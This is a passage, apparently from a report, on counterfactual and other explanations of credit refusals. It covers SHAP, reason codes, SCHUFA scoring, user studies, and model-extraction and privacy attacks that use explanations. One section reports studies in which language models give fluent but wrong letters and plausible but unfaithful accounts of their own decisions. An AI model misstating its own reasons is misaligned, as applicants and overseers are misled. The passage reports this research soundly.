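The explanation rights in the GDPR, the AI Act and the Consumer Credit Directive do not require a lender to approve a later application. Under the directive, the lender must assess the borrower before each new agreement and may lend only if repayment is likely. An applicant could try to rely on national contract law or on rules against misleading statements, but an explanation worded in the past tense contains very little that could count as a promise.

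In their 2017 paper, Wachter and colleagues proposed that companies "could contractually agree" to give a person the preferred outcome if the person met the terms within a specified period (quoted in Ferrario and Loi, 2020, *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events*).

There is a good case for binding lenders in this way. The applicant may have spent months and a lot of money on the change, while the lender decides when to retrain its model and is better able to foresee the result. Ferrario and Loi argue that repeated disappointments of this kind damage trust in lenders and their models.

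The main argument against a strict duty is that the new model may be right. After a sudden economic downturn, honouring every past counterfactual could mean making many loans that the lender now expects borrowers to default on, and Ferrario and Loi warn that this could cause the lender to fail. These loans would also harm borrowers who could not repay them. A strict duty might also make explanations worse, since lenders would have a reason to recommend larger changes than necessary or changes that few applicants could make.

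This argument is much weaker when the model has changed only a little. If the example applicant's score were in log-odds, a shortfall of 0.1 would raise a default risk of 5 percent to about 5.5 percent. The applicant would still be likely to repay, so the directive would not obviously prevent the lender from honouring the explanation.

Ferrario and Loi propose that lenders state the limits of their commitment in advance. A lender could set an expiry date, or say that the commitment lapses if a public economic index moves by more than a certain amount. It could also give probabilities, for example that it expects to honour 90 percent of its explanations in normal conditions and 70 percent in certain named circumstances. They would like lenders to tell applicants this along with the explanation, so that applicants can judge whether the effort is worth the risk.

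They also suggest adding past counterfactuals to the training data as approved cases, so that the new model learns to accept them. This is riskier, because the model would learn from invented borrowers, for whom there are no observed repayments. Ganesh and colleagues' approach seems safer, since it only selects the model that keeps the most earlier explanations valid from a set of equally good new models.

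For ordinary consumer loans, a commitment of perhaps six months, with stated exceptions, looks like a reasonable compromise. During that time the lender could keep using the old model for returning applicants, while still checking that they can afford the loan. The example applicant who repaid the whole debt would then get the loan despite the new constant. The applicant with the new job would still be refused unless the lender had also explained that changing employer resets job tenure to zero.

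## How counterfactuals compare with reason codes, feature attribution and simple scorecards

A counterfactual about income leaves out job tenure, so it doesn't show the example applicant that changing jobs would lower their score. Other kinds of explanation cover more of the inputs behind a refusal, but most don't show what would have been enough for approval.

### SHAP and LIME on the example applicant

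To calculate SHAP values, the lender needs an average to compare the applicant with. Suppose its applicants earn 3,000 euros a month on average, owe 4,000 euros, have missed 0.25 payments in the last year and have been in their jobs for six years. Their average score is −2.0 + 3.0 − 0.8 − 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.6. The example applicant's score of −1.2 is 1.8 lower. In an additive formula, an input's share of this gap, its SHAP value, is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average:

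| Input | Applicant | Average | Weight | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income (thousand euros) | 2.4 | 3.0 | +1.0 | −0.6 |
| Debt (thousand euros) | 6 | 4 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.25 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| Years in present job | 4 | 6 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| **Total** | | | | **−1.8** |

Boosted trees need a more general rule, because the effect of one input can depend on another. The program puts the inputs in some order and fills in the applicant's values one at a time, while the remaining inputs vary as they do in the data. At each step it records how much the average output changes. An input's SHAP value is the average of its changes over all possible orders:

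SHAP value of input i = average over all orders of [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here S is the set of inputs that come before i in the order, and v(S) is the model's average output when only the inputs in S have the applicant's values. The number of possible orders grows from 24 with four inputs to more than two quintillion with 20. TreeSHAP, a version for models built from decision trees, uses their structure to compute the result without going through every order.

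The tree discussed earlier subtracts 0.5 for a missed payment only if the person has also spent less than two years in their job. For a person who meets neither condition, adding either one leaves the score unchanged, and then adding the other subtracts the full 0.5. Averaged over the two orders, each input gets −0.25. Someone who reads these shares as advice would expect a clean payment record to restore 0.25 points to a person who meets both conditions, but it would restore the full 0.5, because the tree subtracts nothing unless both conditions hold.

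LIME calculates its shares differently. It makes many altered copies of the applicant's record, runs them through the model, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the real record. For the example applicant, it would recover the four weights exactly, since the lender's formula is already linear. With trees, the result depends on how much the copies differ from the real record. If a tree tests whether debt is above 5,000 euros, LIME would find no effect of debt using copies with debts between 5,800 and 6,200 euros, but would find one using copies with debts between 3,000 and 9,000 euros.

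### What the shares tell an applicant

Unlike a counterfactual about income, the SHAP values show the example applicant that all four inputs were worse than average and that the missed payment hurt the score as much as the low income did.

But the SHAP values do not show how to get approved. They add up to −1.8, which is the distance to the average applicant, but the applicant is only 1.2 below the cut-off. Income has one of the two largest shares, yet raising it to the average of 3,000 euros gives a score of −0.6, which is still a refusal. A clean payment record alone gives −0.4, also a refusal. Both changes together give 0.2, which is enough for approval, but the applicant would need to know the cut-off to work this out.

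People also have to know how to read the numbers. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study with experts on explanations under the GDPR, used SHAP plots for a person whom the system had refused credit. One plot starts from an average value of 0.7 for "good credit" and ends at this person's 0.32. A second starts from 0.3 for "bad credit" and ends at 0.68. An applicant could easily misread these plots because red marks positive SHAP values and blue marks negative ones, so an input that counted against the person is blue in the first plot and red in the second.

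The sign of a SHAP value can be confusing even without a plot, because it depends on the comparison group. Four years in the current job adds 0.4 to the example applicant's score, yet its SHAP value is −0.2. A lender that uses SHAP should therefore name the comparison group in the letter.

### Reason codes in the United States

American lenders have given reasons for refusals for decades. Barocas and colleagues describe the rules as they stood in 2019. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to send an adverse action notice with the specific reasons. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a similar list of up to four key factors. Regulation B has no strict maximum, but lenders usually keep to four as well. The basic duty comes from Acts of Congress, so a regulator could change its guidance on how to pick the reasons but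 not abolish the notices.

The regulation's sample form offers phrases such as "length of employment", "bankruptcy" and "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". A lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. Neither the statutes nor the regulation defines a principal reason precisely, but an official interpretation from 1985 suggests two ways to identify one. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who scored at or just above the cut-off.

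For an additive scorecard, the first comparison produces the same numbers as SHAP. The example applicant's income and missed payment are each 0.6 below average, debt is 0.4 below and job tenure is 0.2 below. For the second comparison, suppose that people who only just qualify earn 2,600 euros on average, owe 5,000 euros, have missed 0.25 payments and have been in their jobs for six years, which gives a score of 0. The missed payment is then the main reason, at 0.6 below their average, and the other three inputs are each 0.2 below. These gaps add up to the applicant's shortfall of 1.2, so the second comparison is more useful to somebody who wants to know why they missed the cut-off, though Barocas and colleagues are not sure that firms use either method.

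Reason codes are much vaguer than counterfactuals. The official interpretation lets a lender write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence", so the applicant may not learn whether the period was too short or too long. The notice also does not have to state how large a change would have been enough. However, a counterfactual could mention only the example applicant's income, whereas a US notice would have to include the missed payment under the rule on principal reasons.

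Barocas and colleagues connect this difference to two ideas of respect for applicants. In their account, a lender that gives principal reasons respects applicants' entitlement to know what it held against them, even if they can do nothing about it, while a lender that gives a counterfactual respects their wish to plan their next step. The legislative history of the Act suggests that Congress wanted some of both, because it expected rejected applicants to learn "where and how their credit status is deficient". A refused applicant in Europe may also want both, and the lender can provide them in one letter that gives the main reasons first, then one or two changes that would have been enough for approval.

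Germany now has a similar duty for credit bureaus. Since 20 November 2026, SCHUFA has had to disclose what influences its score most (Schaaf 2026, *Schufa*). The duty presumably comes from § 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, which took effect that month. It covers the bureau's score but not the bank's refusal. SCHUFA does not record income, so a person refused mainly because of a low income would learn little about the refusal from the disclosure.

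### Publishing the whole scorecard

A lender or credit bureau can avoid choosing which factors to mention by publishing its scorecard. SCHUFA did this with its new score, which launched on 17 March 2026 according to BBVA's customer guide, *The new SCHUFA score*. The new score uses twelve criteria, while the old one used around 100 (Hesse 2026, *Neuer Schufa-Score*). Expatica, a website for foreigners in Germany, lists recent instalment loans and the remaining terms of current loans among the twelve.

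SCHUFA gives a person no points if their oldest bank contract is less than three months old and 69 points if it is at least 20 years old. This criterion and those for payment defaults, inquiries about accounts and cards, and the age of the current address together account for up to 544 of the 999 points.

The published rules let people work out their own counterfactuals. Suppose somebody applies for three credit cards to compare them, one every two months, and each application leads to an inquiry. They lose all 117 points for this criterion. If they had applied for all three in the same fortnight, only one inquiry would have counted, because SCHUFA treats several inquiries within 28 days as one. Inquiries made up 40 percent of the weighting in the old bank score, twice as much as now.

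Publication also gives people something specific to object to. vzbv documents complaints to advice centres in which consumers asked why switching banks to save on fees should lose them points, and what their home had to do with their finances. One 22-year-old felt that the score treated normal circumstances for his age as risk factors. The table supports him in one respect, since he would have needed a bank contract from the age of two to get the full 69 points. SHAP values or a counterfactual would have shown him that the contract's age mattered, but probably not that nobody his age could get the maximum.

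None of these explanations says why a criterion belongs in the score. Górski argues that this makes technical explanations inadequate for borrowers, and that lenders should also justify their decisions by legal and social standards. SCHUFA gives a statistical reason for using the address criterion, which is that people who have lived at an address for only a short time are more likely to get into payment difficulties. That reason may not persuade someone who moved for a better job.

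A published score still does not fully explain a refusal. The consumer can calculate how many points a longer tenancy would add, but not whether they would change the bank's decision, because the bank does not disclose its cut-off. In September 2026, reporters from NDR and the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* found that SCHUFA has models besides the published one, including a separate mortgage score, according to Hesse. Companies can get additional creditworthiness data on request. Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026) reports that SCHUFA rejected the accusation that it was less transparent than it claimed. ntv's *Bericht* (2026) described consumer advocates as disappointed.

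The Court of Justice requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied". If a bank refuses a mortgage because of the separate mortgage score, the points for the public score may therefore mislead the applicant about the reasons. In June, vzbv asked whether the new German rules would reliably cover all external credit scores.

Knowing the points does not make it easy to correct an error, either. One person in vzbv's report wanted SCHUFA to correct the age of his address. SCHUFA offered to do so only if he sent a registration certificate, which he would have to pay for. It did not tell him where the wrong date had come from.

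The usual objection to simple scorecards is that they predict less well. Complex models gained 3 to 5 points of AUC in the 2015 benchmark, which means they would correctly rank three to five more of every 100 pairs of one good borrower and one defaulter. Borrowers also benefit when a better model approves people whom a cruder one would refuse. But boosted points tables often predict almost as well as opaque models, so a lender should measure the difference on its own data before claiming that it needs an opaque one.

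### What people like and what they understand

In a 2021 survey of 100 counterfactual methods, Keane and colleagues found that only seven had been compared with another method in a user study. Most studies found counterfactuals more useful than no explanation. In some, counterfactuals took more mental effort than other kinds of explanation, or did no better.

Many experiments ask people what they think of an explanation, which is easier than testing what they learned from it. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) had 167 people rate counterfactuals, each shown as a table with the changed values highlighted. They answered questions such as whether the explanation was satisfying and whether the model's prediction was accurate. People can be satisfied with an explanation they have misunderstood, so these ratings are poor evidence that they could use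 it.

*Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) also measured preference, comparing two versions of a semi-factual explanation. Semi-factuals are closely related to counterfactuals, but describe a change that would *not* have altered the decision, such as "Even if you had owed 3,000 euros instead of 6,000, we would have refused the loan." The more informative version adds the input that keeps the decision the same, which for the example applicant could be the missed payment. Each participant saw 32 loan cases. Participants found the more informative version more useful in 80 percent of comparisons about refused loans and 69 percent of those about approved loans. Together with the earlier finding that people rate counterfactuals with two or three changes above those with one, this suggests that people do not always want the shortest explanation.

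*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) comes closer to testing understanding. In its experiment, 288 people, most with little experience of lending, decided whether to accept loan applications. One group had no AI, and another saw only the AI's prediction, its confidence and its accuracy. Each of the other four groups also saw one type of explanation, based on similar cases, feature attribution, rules or counterfactuals. Everyone practised on eight applications with feedback, then judged eight more without it and earned a small bonus for each correct decision.

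Counterfactuals raised the log-odds of a correct decision by 0.39 and feature attribution by 0.34. An increase of 0.39 multiplies the odds by about 1.5, which would take someone from 60 percent of cases right to about 69 percent. Neither effect met the strict significance level Cau and Spano had set (p < 0.01), and the difference between the two is too small to show that either works better.

They then separated the cases in which the AI was right from those in which it was wrong. The coefficient for the effect of counterfactuals on accuracy was 0.87, and their interaction with a correct AI prediction was −0.84, so almost the whole benefit seems to have come from cases where the AI was wrong. Seeing what would have changed the result may have helped people notice when the result made no sense. That would be useful to a loan officer who reviews refusals, but the analysis was exploratory and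 would need repeating.

The same people rated counterfactuals significantly harder to follow than feature attribution, even though their decisions with counterfactuals were at least as accurate. A bank that chose its explanation by surveying customers could therefore pick the one that feels clearer over one that works as well or better.

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, had 236 participants estimate house prices with the help of an AI. Participants saw either no explanation, feature importance scores, a single counterfactual or a counterfactual with intervals. For the example applicant, a counterfactual with intervals could be: "We would have approved any application with an income of at least 3,400 euros, a debt of at most 5,000 euros, no more than one missed payment and at least four years in the present job." The worst record within these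 limits scores exactly 0. Unlike the sentence about 3,600 euros, this explanation would have warned the applicant about changing jobs.

People with interval explanations estimated prices more accurately than people with none. The coefficients for the size of the error were −0.164 for intervals, −0.123 for single counterfactuals and −0.097 for feature importance, and only the coefficient for intervals was significant. The differences between the three kinds of explanation were not significant, so Röber and colleagues overstate their results when they write that they clearly show the superiority of intervals.

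In the next part of the experiment, which matters more for a right to explanation, participants saw new houses without the AI's estimate and had to guess what it would predict. No group did better than any other, even though one had never seen an explanation. Explanations had helped people use the AI's answer when they could see it, but had not helped them understand how the AI worked. An applicant who wants to know how the lender will judge a different application needs to understand how its scoring system works.

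Interval explanations also made people more willing to let the AI decide, with a large coefficient of 3.99 in log-odds. The effect disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about each house. Relying on the AI was mostly sensible here, since people tended to make larger errors on their own. But for a refused applicant, an explanation that increases trust in the lender's model could discourage a justified complaint.

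Applicants can also draw false conclusions from a correct explanation. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), a loan applicant learns that her current account balance was too low. She is likely to assume that a balance close to the suggested one would also be enough, and that a higher one would not count against her. Both assumptions hold for the example formula once the score is past the cut-off, but they can fail for a complex model. The paper proposes explanation cards to accompany counterfactuals, and these could usefully state whether the two assumptions hold.

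### Fairness and contesting a refusal

There is less evidence on perceived fairness. Keane and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Dodge and colleagues with biased and unbiased models, in which counterfactuals had more impact on people than the other kinds of explanation tested. Neither Cau and Spano nor Röber and colleagues asked participants to contest a decision or measured whether they thought decisions were fair. Their participants acted as lenders or house valuers, whereas someone who has just been refused a loan has more at stake, knows their own finances and may be angry when they read the letter.

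Researchers could test how well explanations help people contest a decision by sending them refusals based on a planted error and counting how many find it and ask for a correction. Suppose the example applicant's missed payment is an error in the bank's records. Reason codes, SHAP values and a points table filled in with the applicant's data would all show the missed payment. The counterfactual about income would not, although one with two changes, no missed payments and a debt of 4,000 euros, would. A single counterfactual would probably do worse on this test than the other methods, unless the lender also listed the data it had used.

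### Explanations in the words of a language model

Lenders can ask a large language model to turn SHAP values, which are numbers such as 0.135, into a letter. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) cites earlier research which found that lay people understood such narratives better than the raw values and preferred them. One letter from the paper's own experiment tells a refused applicant that the requested term of 48 months was far longer than the average of around 18 months among approved applicants, but that their credit history counted in their favour.

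The risk is that the letter is fluent and wrong. Van den Bulck and colleagues trained a random forest on the German Credit data, took 100 applicants whom it refused, and gave five language models each applicant's details and the three largest SHAP values. They then checked whether the letters gave the right value for each input, the right direction of its effect and the right order of importance. The table shows the percentage correct:

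| Language model | Values | Direction | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | 98.9 | 98.0 | 84.0 |
| gpt-4.1 | 100 | 92.7 | 93.0 |
| mistral-large-2512 | 90.0 | 81.0 | 72.3 |
| ministral-14b | 91.7 | 67.8 | 70.3 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 96.1 | 60.5 | 74.0 |

Across the study's four datasets, 86 percent of the errors in direction presented something in the person's favour as a reason for the refusal. In the credit data, having no checking account counterintuitively counted in the applicant's favour, and gpt-4o-mini never described this correctly. An applicant who believed a letter with this error might open an account to improve their chances and lower their score instead. Van den Bulck and colleagues call these errors plausible falsehoods. Applicants can't easily spot them because they sound right.

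The errors can also fall unevenly on different groups. The model gpt-4o-mini tended to name the checking account as the most important factor whatever the SHAP values were. The checking account was more often the top factor for men than for women, so the letters identified the top factor correctly for 90 percent of men but only 65 percent of women. Hiding sex and age from the language model did not generally remove such gaps, because the errors came from the applicants' other data. The two most faithful models showed no significant gaps in accuracy between groups. More expensive models were more faithful overall, so newer and stronger ones will probably make fewer mistakes.

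A lender can check the letters before it sends them, since it already has the correct SHAP values. Van den Bulck and colleagues used another language model to extract the claims from each letter so they could compare them with the data. They checked a sample of 100 letters and found the extraction fully correct in 94. For a counterfactual, the lender may not need a language model. A fixed sentence with gaps for the input, the old value and the new value is clear enough, and the lender can run the altered record through the scoring model to confirm that the sentence is true.

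The problem is more serious if the language model makes the credit decision and then explains it. There may then be no separate list of SHAP values to copy from, and the model's stated reasons may not match what influenced its decision. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) tested this on question-answering tasks by comparing the concepts that most affected a model's answers with the concepts in its explanations. It found plausible but unfaithful explanations, and warns that they can make users overconfident in the model's decisions.

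*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) checks a language model's explanations of its credit judgements against SHAP values calculated from the model's outputs. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) makes a similar comparison for four small open models. These models predicted loan repayment with AUCs between 0.59 and 0.67, where 0.5 is no better than chance, so a lender would have little reason to use them for scoring. Even with a stronger model, the lender should not pass on the model's own explanation as the reasons for a decision. The lender can instead change one item in the application at a time and resubmit it. If the decision changes, the result is a counterfactual that does not depend on the model's explanation.

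## What an explanation reveals about the model and other borrowers

When a lender or credit bureau claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, the authority or court weighing the claim needs to know how much the explanation discloses. Lenders may also worry that applicants who understand a model will game it, or that an explanation will reveal other borrowers' data.

### What a record at the cut-off reveals

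A refusal without an explanation reveals little about a model. An outsider learns only that the example applicant's record is below the cut-off, which would be true under many formulas. A counterfactual adds a second record that lies almost exactly at the cut-off. Any accurate copy of the model must then change its decision for this applicant at an income of 3,600 euros, which rules out most of those formulas.

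Dissanayake and Dutta prove in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) that if the lender uses straight-line distance, the line from a refused record to its nearest counterfactual meets the boundary between refusal and approval at a right angle. The explanation therefore shows where the boundary is and, through the direction of the change, how it slopes there.

In a scorecard the boundary has the same slope everywhere. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* that a single counterfactual is then enough to recover the whole boundary if the distance measure is smooth, as straight-line distance is. If the lender instead measures distance by adding up absolute changes, the number of counterfactuals needed is the number of inputs plus one, or five for the example formula.

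Under the squared distance, the example applicant's nearest counterfactual was about 430 euros more income, 3,090 euros less debt and a year and a half longer in the job. The sizes of these changes depend on the model's weights, so someone who knew the distance measure could infer how the three weights compare. Under the absolute distance, the nearest counterfactual was full repayment of the debt, which reveals much less about the weights on income and job tenure.

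These proofs assume that the outsider can ask about any record and that the lender always returns the exact nearest counterfactual. They do not cover fixed or categorical inputs, which are common in credit data.

### How well researchers have copied models

Complex models have curved or jagged boundaries, so copying them takes more counterfactuals. Researchers usually measure success by the share of test records on which the copy and the original make the same decision.

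Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, copied neural networks trained on three datasets, including one on Taiwanese credit card customers. With 250 queries, the copies matched the originals on about 90 percent or more of records. With 1,000 queries, the match reached 98 percent on the credit card data. A copy made from 4,948 decisions without explanations matched on 88.5 percent, so agreement was already high without counterfactuals, though they improved it a good deal.

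To copy the model closely, a person also needs realistic records to query it with. On census income data, the copy agreed with the model 94 to 95 percent of the time after 1,000 queries if the records came from the same population as the training data, and 84 to 86 percent of the time if they were random.

In those tests the outsider received explanations of both favourable and unfavourable decisions, although a lender has little reason to explain favourable ones. Dissanayake and Dutta allowed explanations of unfavourable decisions only. With 400 queries, their copies still agreed with the original neural networks on 94 to 99 percent of test records. The figure was 96 percent on HELOC, a dataset about home equity credit lines.

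Their theory is more reassuring for models with many inputs. If the set of approved records has no dents or holes, the expected share of disagreements shrinks in proportion to at least

n^(−2/(d − 1))

where n is the number of queries and d the number of inputs. At this rate, halving the disagreements takes about 2.8 times as many queries with four inputs, but more than 700 times as many with 20. In tests on synthetic data the error fell faster than this, so a lender should not treat the formula as a guarantee of safety.

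*From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) proves that an outsider can use exact nearest counterfactuals to make a perfect copy of a tree-based model, including a boosted one. In the worst case, the number of queries grows with the number of thresholds on each input, multiplied together. Four inputs with ten thresholds each could require something like 10,000 queries, and a real credit model has more inputs. The experiments covered single decision trees, some trained on credit data, and random forests trained on criminal justice data, but no boosted trees. The outsider must also be able to limit each search to a chosen range of values, which a refusal letter does not allow.

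A copy that agrees closely with the original model overall can still be wrong about a particular person. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) found that copies which all agreed closely with the original could give conflicting results for up to 10 percent of people. A competitor could probably tolerate such errors. They matter more when applicants pool their explanations to estimate their chances before they apply, a use that Dissanayake and Dutta consider beneficial.

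### What one applicant learns

A refused applicant receives one or a few explanations about their own record. To collect 400 explanations, a competitor would have to submit hundreds of false applications or persuade hundreds of refused applicants to share their letters.

According to AlgorithmWatch's *SCHUFA, a black box*, more than 3,000 people donated their SCHUFA credit reports in 2018 to OpenSCHUFA, a German crowdsourcing project that AlgorithmWatch ran with the Open Knowledge Foundation Germany. Journalists analysed about 2,000 of the reports. They found people with rather poor ratings on whom SCHUFA held no negative information, and a case in which two versions of the score differed by up to 10 percent. AlgorithmWatch does not mention a reconstructed formula, but 2,000 counterfactuals from one lender would probably reveal much more about its model than 2,000 credit reports.

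The case for secrecy is therefore weak for a single letter and much stronger for a public website where anyone can try out incomes and debts without limit. Switching to another kind of explanation would not remove the risk. *Cutpurse* (2026) cites research in which feature-importance explanations also reduced the number of queries needed to copy a model.

A scoring formula may also be less useful to a competitor than the data it is applied to. SCHUFA has published the points for its newest score but not the records it applies them to, so a competitor with the points table would still lack the data. IT Finanzmagazin's *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026) reports that business customers can buy further information from a pool of up to 40 characteristics, such as the number of existing loans.

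### Other borrowers' records

Some methods, such as NICE, build explanations from the records of real people. In the earlier example, NICE used only two of the accepted neighbour's values, a clean payment record and a debt of 3,000 euros, which would hardly identify anyone.

An explanation that includes another applicant's complete record could reveal private details about that person. Suppose it describes an approved applicant as a 58-year-old vet in a small town who owes 40,000 euros. Anyone who recognises the vet learns about the debt. *Private Counterfactual Retrieval* (2024) uses the term "linkage attacks" for attempts to extract private details from such an explanation. Unlike the risk of someone copying the model, this risk exists even if each applicant receives only one explanation.

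In a different attack, membership inference, somebody tries to find out whether a known person's record was in the training data. Success could reveal that the person once borrowed from that lender. The attack can work because models often fit their training records unusually closely, which may also affect the counterfactuals. *Accurate, Explainable, and Private Models* (2023) describes two successful attacks of this kind from Pawelczyk and colleagues' *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse* (2022).

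*Explanations Leak* (2026) also calls counterfactual-based membership attacks highly effective. But the attacker normally needs most of the person's data already, and in lending would learn only that the person had been a customer. Linkage looks like the more serious problem for borrowers, and lenders can avoid most of it by never showing a real person's record.

### When applicants game the score

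A pay rise makes repayment more likely, but replacing a debt with a private loan from a relative improves only the score. After reading the explanation, an applicant could also falsely report an income of 3,600 euros on the next form. Lenders can often detect this fraud by asking for payslips, but a private loan from a relative is harder to find.

Research on strategic behaviour models these responses as a game. The lender sets a rule, and applicants change their data if approval is worth more to them than the effort and expense of the change. A lender that expects this adjusts the rule in advance.

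Suppose most applicants can easily add 0.5 to their score without becoming more likely to repay. The lender raises the cut-off from 0 to 0.5, which cancels the gain for those who use the trick. It now rejects an honest applicant with a score of 0.3, whom it would have approved before. Gaming therefore harms some people who do not take part, including those who have no relative with 6,000 euros to lend.

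Secrecy makes it harder for applicants to find ways to game the score, but it also keeps them from learning which real improvements would help. *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior* (2020) treats the choice of explanations as part of the lender's strategy. In its model, a lender gains from disclosing changes that make repayment more likely and loses from disclosing changes that are easy to fake. But the explanations that are best for the lender may not be the most informative. If a debt that is easy to hide caused the refusal, an explanation that left it out would mislead the applicant. The lender would do better to verify the debt or give it less weight.

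There is some evidence that people adapt to a published score. vzbv reports that consumers told advice centres they felt forced to consider their SCHUFA score when changing providers or signing contracts. Someone who keeps an expensive bank account to protect their score loses money without becoming more likely to repay. Such cases do not show that gaming has made the score less accurate. American lenders have given applicants reasons for refusals for decades and still rely on scores, which suggests that at least limited disclosure is manageable.

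### Countermeasures and what they cost

Limiting the number of explanations barely affects an ordinary applicant, since the one they receive can be as precise as before, but it disadvantages people who want to explore several options. A lender can tie each explanation to a real application and check the applicant's identity. Monitoring for suspicious patterns is less reliable because, as Aïvodji and colleagues point out, a few hundred queries can look like normal use and an attacker can spread them over several accounts.

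Explaining only refusals adds little protection for a scorecard. When closeness is measured by straight-line distance, Dissanayake and Dutta put the chance of recovering a linear model from n random records at 1 − (1 − v)ⁿ, where v is the share of all possible records that the model refuses. If v is 30 percent, ten records give a 97 percent chance.

The type of counterfactual can matter more. Dissanayake and Dutta copied a neural network trained on the HELOC data from several types, with these results on test records:

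| Explanations used | Agreement, 100 queries | Agreement, 200 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest, straight-line distance | 95% | 96% |
| Nearest, sum of absolute changes | 95% | 96% |
| DiCE, some inputs fixed | 94% | 95% |
| Nearest real accepted record | 95% | 96% |
| ROAR, with a safety margin | 92% | 95% |
| Records from an autoencoder | 80% | 82% |

ROAR's safety margin requires applicants to change more than they currently need to, but it made little difference after 200 queries. For scorecards, Otto and colleagues find that a margin adds only one ordinary query per counterfactual.

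Only the synthetic records from the autoencoder made copying much harder. They probably showed less accurately where the cut-off lies, which would also make them less precise as advice. Synthetic records can still expose private information, because a generator can reproduce parts of its training data. *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) tests counterfactuals with attacks first developed for synthetic data.

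A lender can also give ranges instead of exact values. If it uses income bands of 500 euros, the example applicant's target of 3,600 euros falls in the band from 3,500 to 4,000. Because an income of 3,500 euros still leads to a refusal, the lender would have to name the next band, and the applicant might aim 400 euros too high. *Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) found ranges useful against linkage. It also tested a stricter rule that required every published profile to fit at least two people. This usually protected sensitive details better but made many explanations invalid.

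Differential privacy adds random noise to a calculation so that no single person's record has much effect on the result. *Accurate, Explainable, and Private Models* uses it to generate recourse, and *Explanations Leak* finds that training a model this way does not necessarily make its explanations worse. Differential privacy protects people in the training data, but *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that use explanations, lists model confidentiality among what differentially private explanations do not protect. It also describes a test on two image datasets in which slightly altering the explanations changed an attack's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

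*Private Counterfactual Retrieval With Immutable Features* (Meel, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2024) describes a privacy-preserving search that lets an applicant find the nearest accepted record in a lender's database without revealing to the lender their own data or which inputs they cannot change. The search gives an exact answer but requires more communication between the applicant and the lender. After a refusal the lender already has the applicant's data, so the method would be more useful to people who want to check their chances before they apply. It also returns a real borrower's record, which brings back the risk of linkage unless the lender fills the database with synthetic records.

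## Whether a counterfactual explanation meets the legal wording

When Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations in 2017, they thought these would do more than the GDPR required. They agreed with the sceptics that the regulation contained no binding right to have an individual decision explained. They wanted companies to provide counterfactuals on request for both favourable and unfavourable decisions, even if an employee had taken part in making them.

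The Court of Justice has since recognised a right to an explanation of the individual result, so lenders need to know whether a counterfactual is enough.

### Three aims without opening the model

Wachter and colleagues argue that applicants can understand a refusal, contest it and get a different result next time without knowing how the model works internally.

A counterfactual can help applicants understand a decision because it is short and concerns their own case, unlike a privacy notice written for all customers. It also reveals little about the scoring formula, and has been called a minimal form of disclosure about the "logic involved".

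Their argument about contesting decisions starts from a gap in Article 16 of the GDPR. The article lets people correct inaccurate data, but a company does not have to tell them which entries influenced a decision most, so some people might have to check tens of thousands of items. A counterfactual narrows the search. If the bank tells the example applicant that an income of 3,600 euros instead of 2,400 would have been enough, and the applicant does earn 3,600, the applicant can see that the bank has the wrong income on file.

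How much an explanation of the first decision helps depends on how the lender handles the complaint. It makes no practical difference if an employee decides afresh and ignores the model. It can help if the employee considers the model's result alongside the applicant's objections, or checks the data and runs the model again. It can also help if the lender reruns the model without any human involvement, but that would probably breach the Consumer Credit Directive, which entitles borrowers to human intervention.

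Counterfactuals are most useful for the third aim, getting a better result next time. Wachter and colleagues concede that the GDPR does not directly address this aim, and Article 86 of the AI Act and Article 18(8) of the directive do not mention it.

Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025) write in *Explaining Explainability* that the Court of Justice seems to have had local counterfactual explanations in mind in the Dun & Bradstreet case, although the judgment leaves the national court to decide whether they are sufficient.

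### What a single counterfactual leaves out

A counterfactual omits most of the factors behind a refusal. Barocas and colleagues explain that this is deliberate, because a list of changes to every input would overwhelm the reader. But the omission weakens the argument that counterfactuals help applicants find errors, since a counterfactual that mentions only income would not reveal a wrongly recorded missed payment.

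A counterfactual also does not show whether the lender was allowed to use the data or the rule. Article 18(3) of the directive, which Górski quotes, requires relevant and accurate information about the consumer's finances that is necessary and proportionate to the credit. The example applicant could accept every figure and still ask why one missed payment should count as much as 4,000 euros of debt when the loan is small, but would not know to ask this after reading only the sentence about income.

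Wachter and colleagues accept part of this objection. They write that counterfactuals do not provide the statistical evidence needed to assess a system for racial bias and may be insufficient where people need to understand the rationale for a decision.

A counterfactual also does not have to contain a good reason. Wachter and colleagues take their definition from the theory of knowledge, in which a fact explains a belief if the person would not have held the belief without it. They add that the belief need not be true, and give the example of trusting people because they are Capricorns. A model that had learned to give higher scores to Capricorns might produce the explanation "If you had been born on 5 January, we would have approved the loan." That would correctly describe what the model did, but it would not justify the refusal.

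### Górski's case for justification

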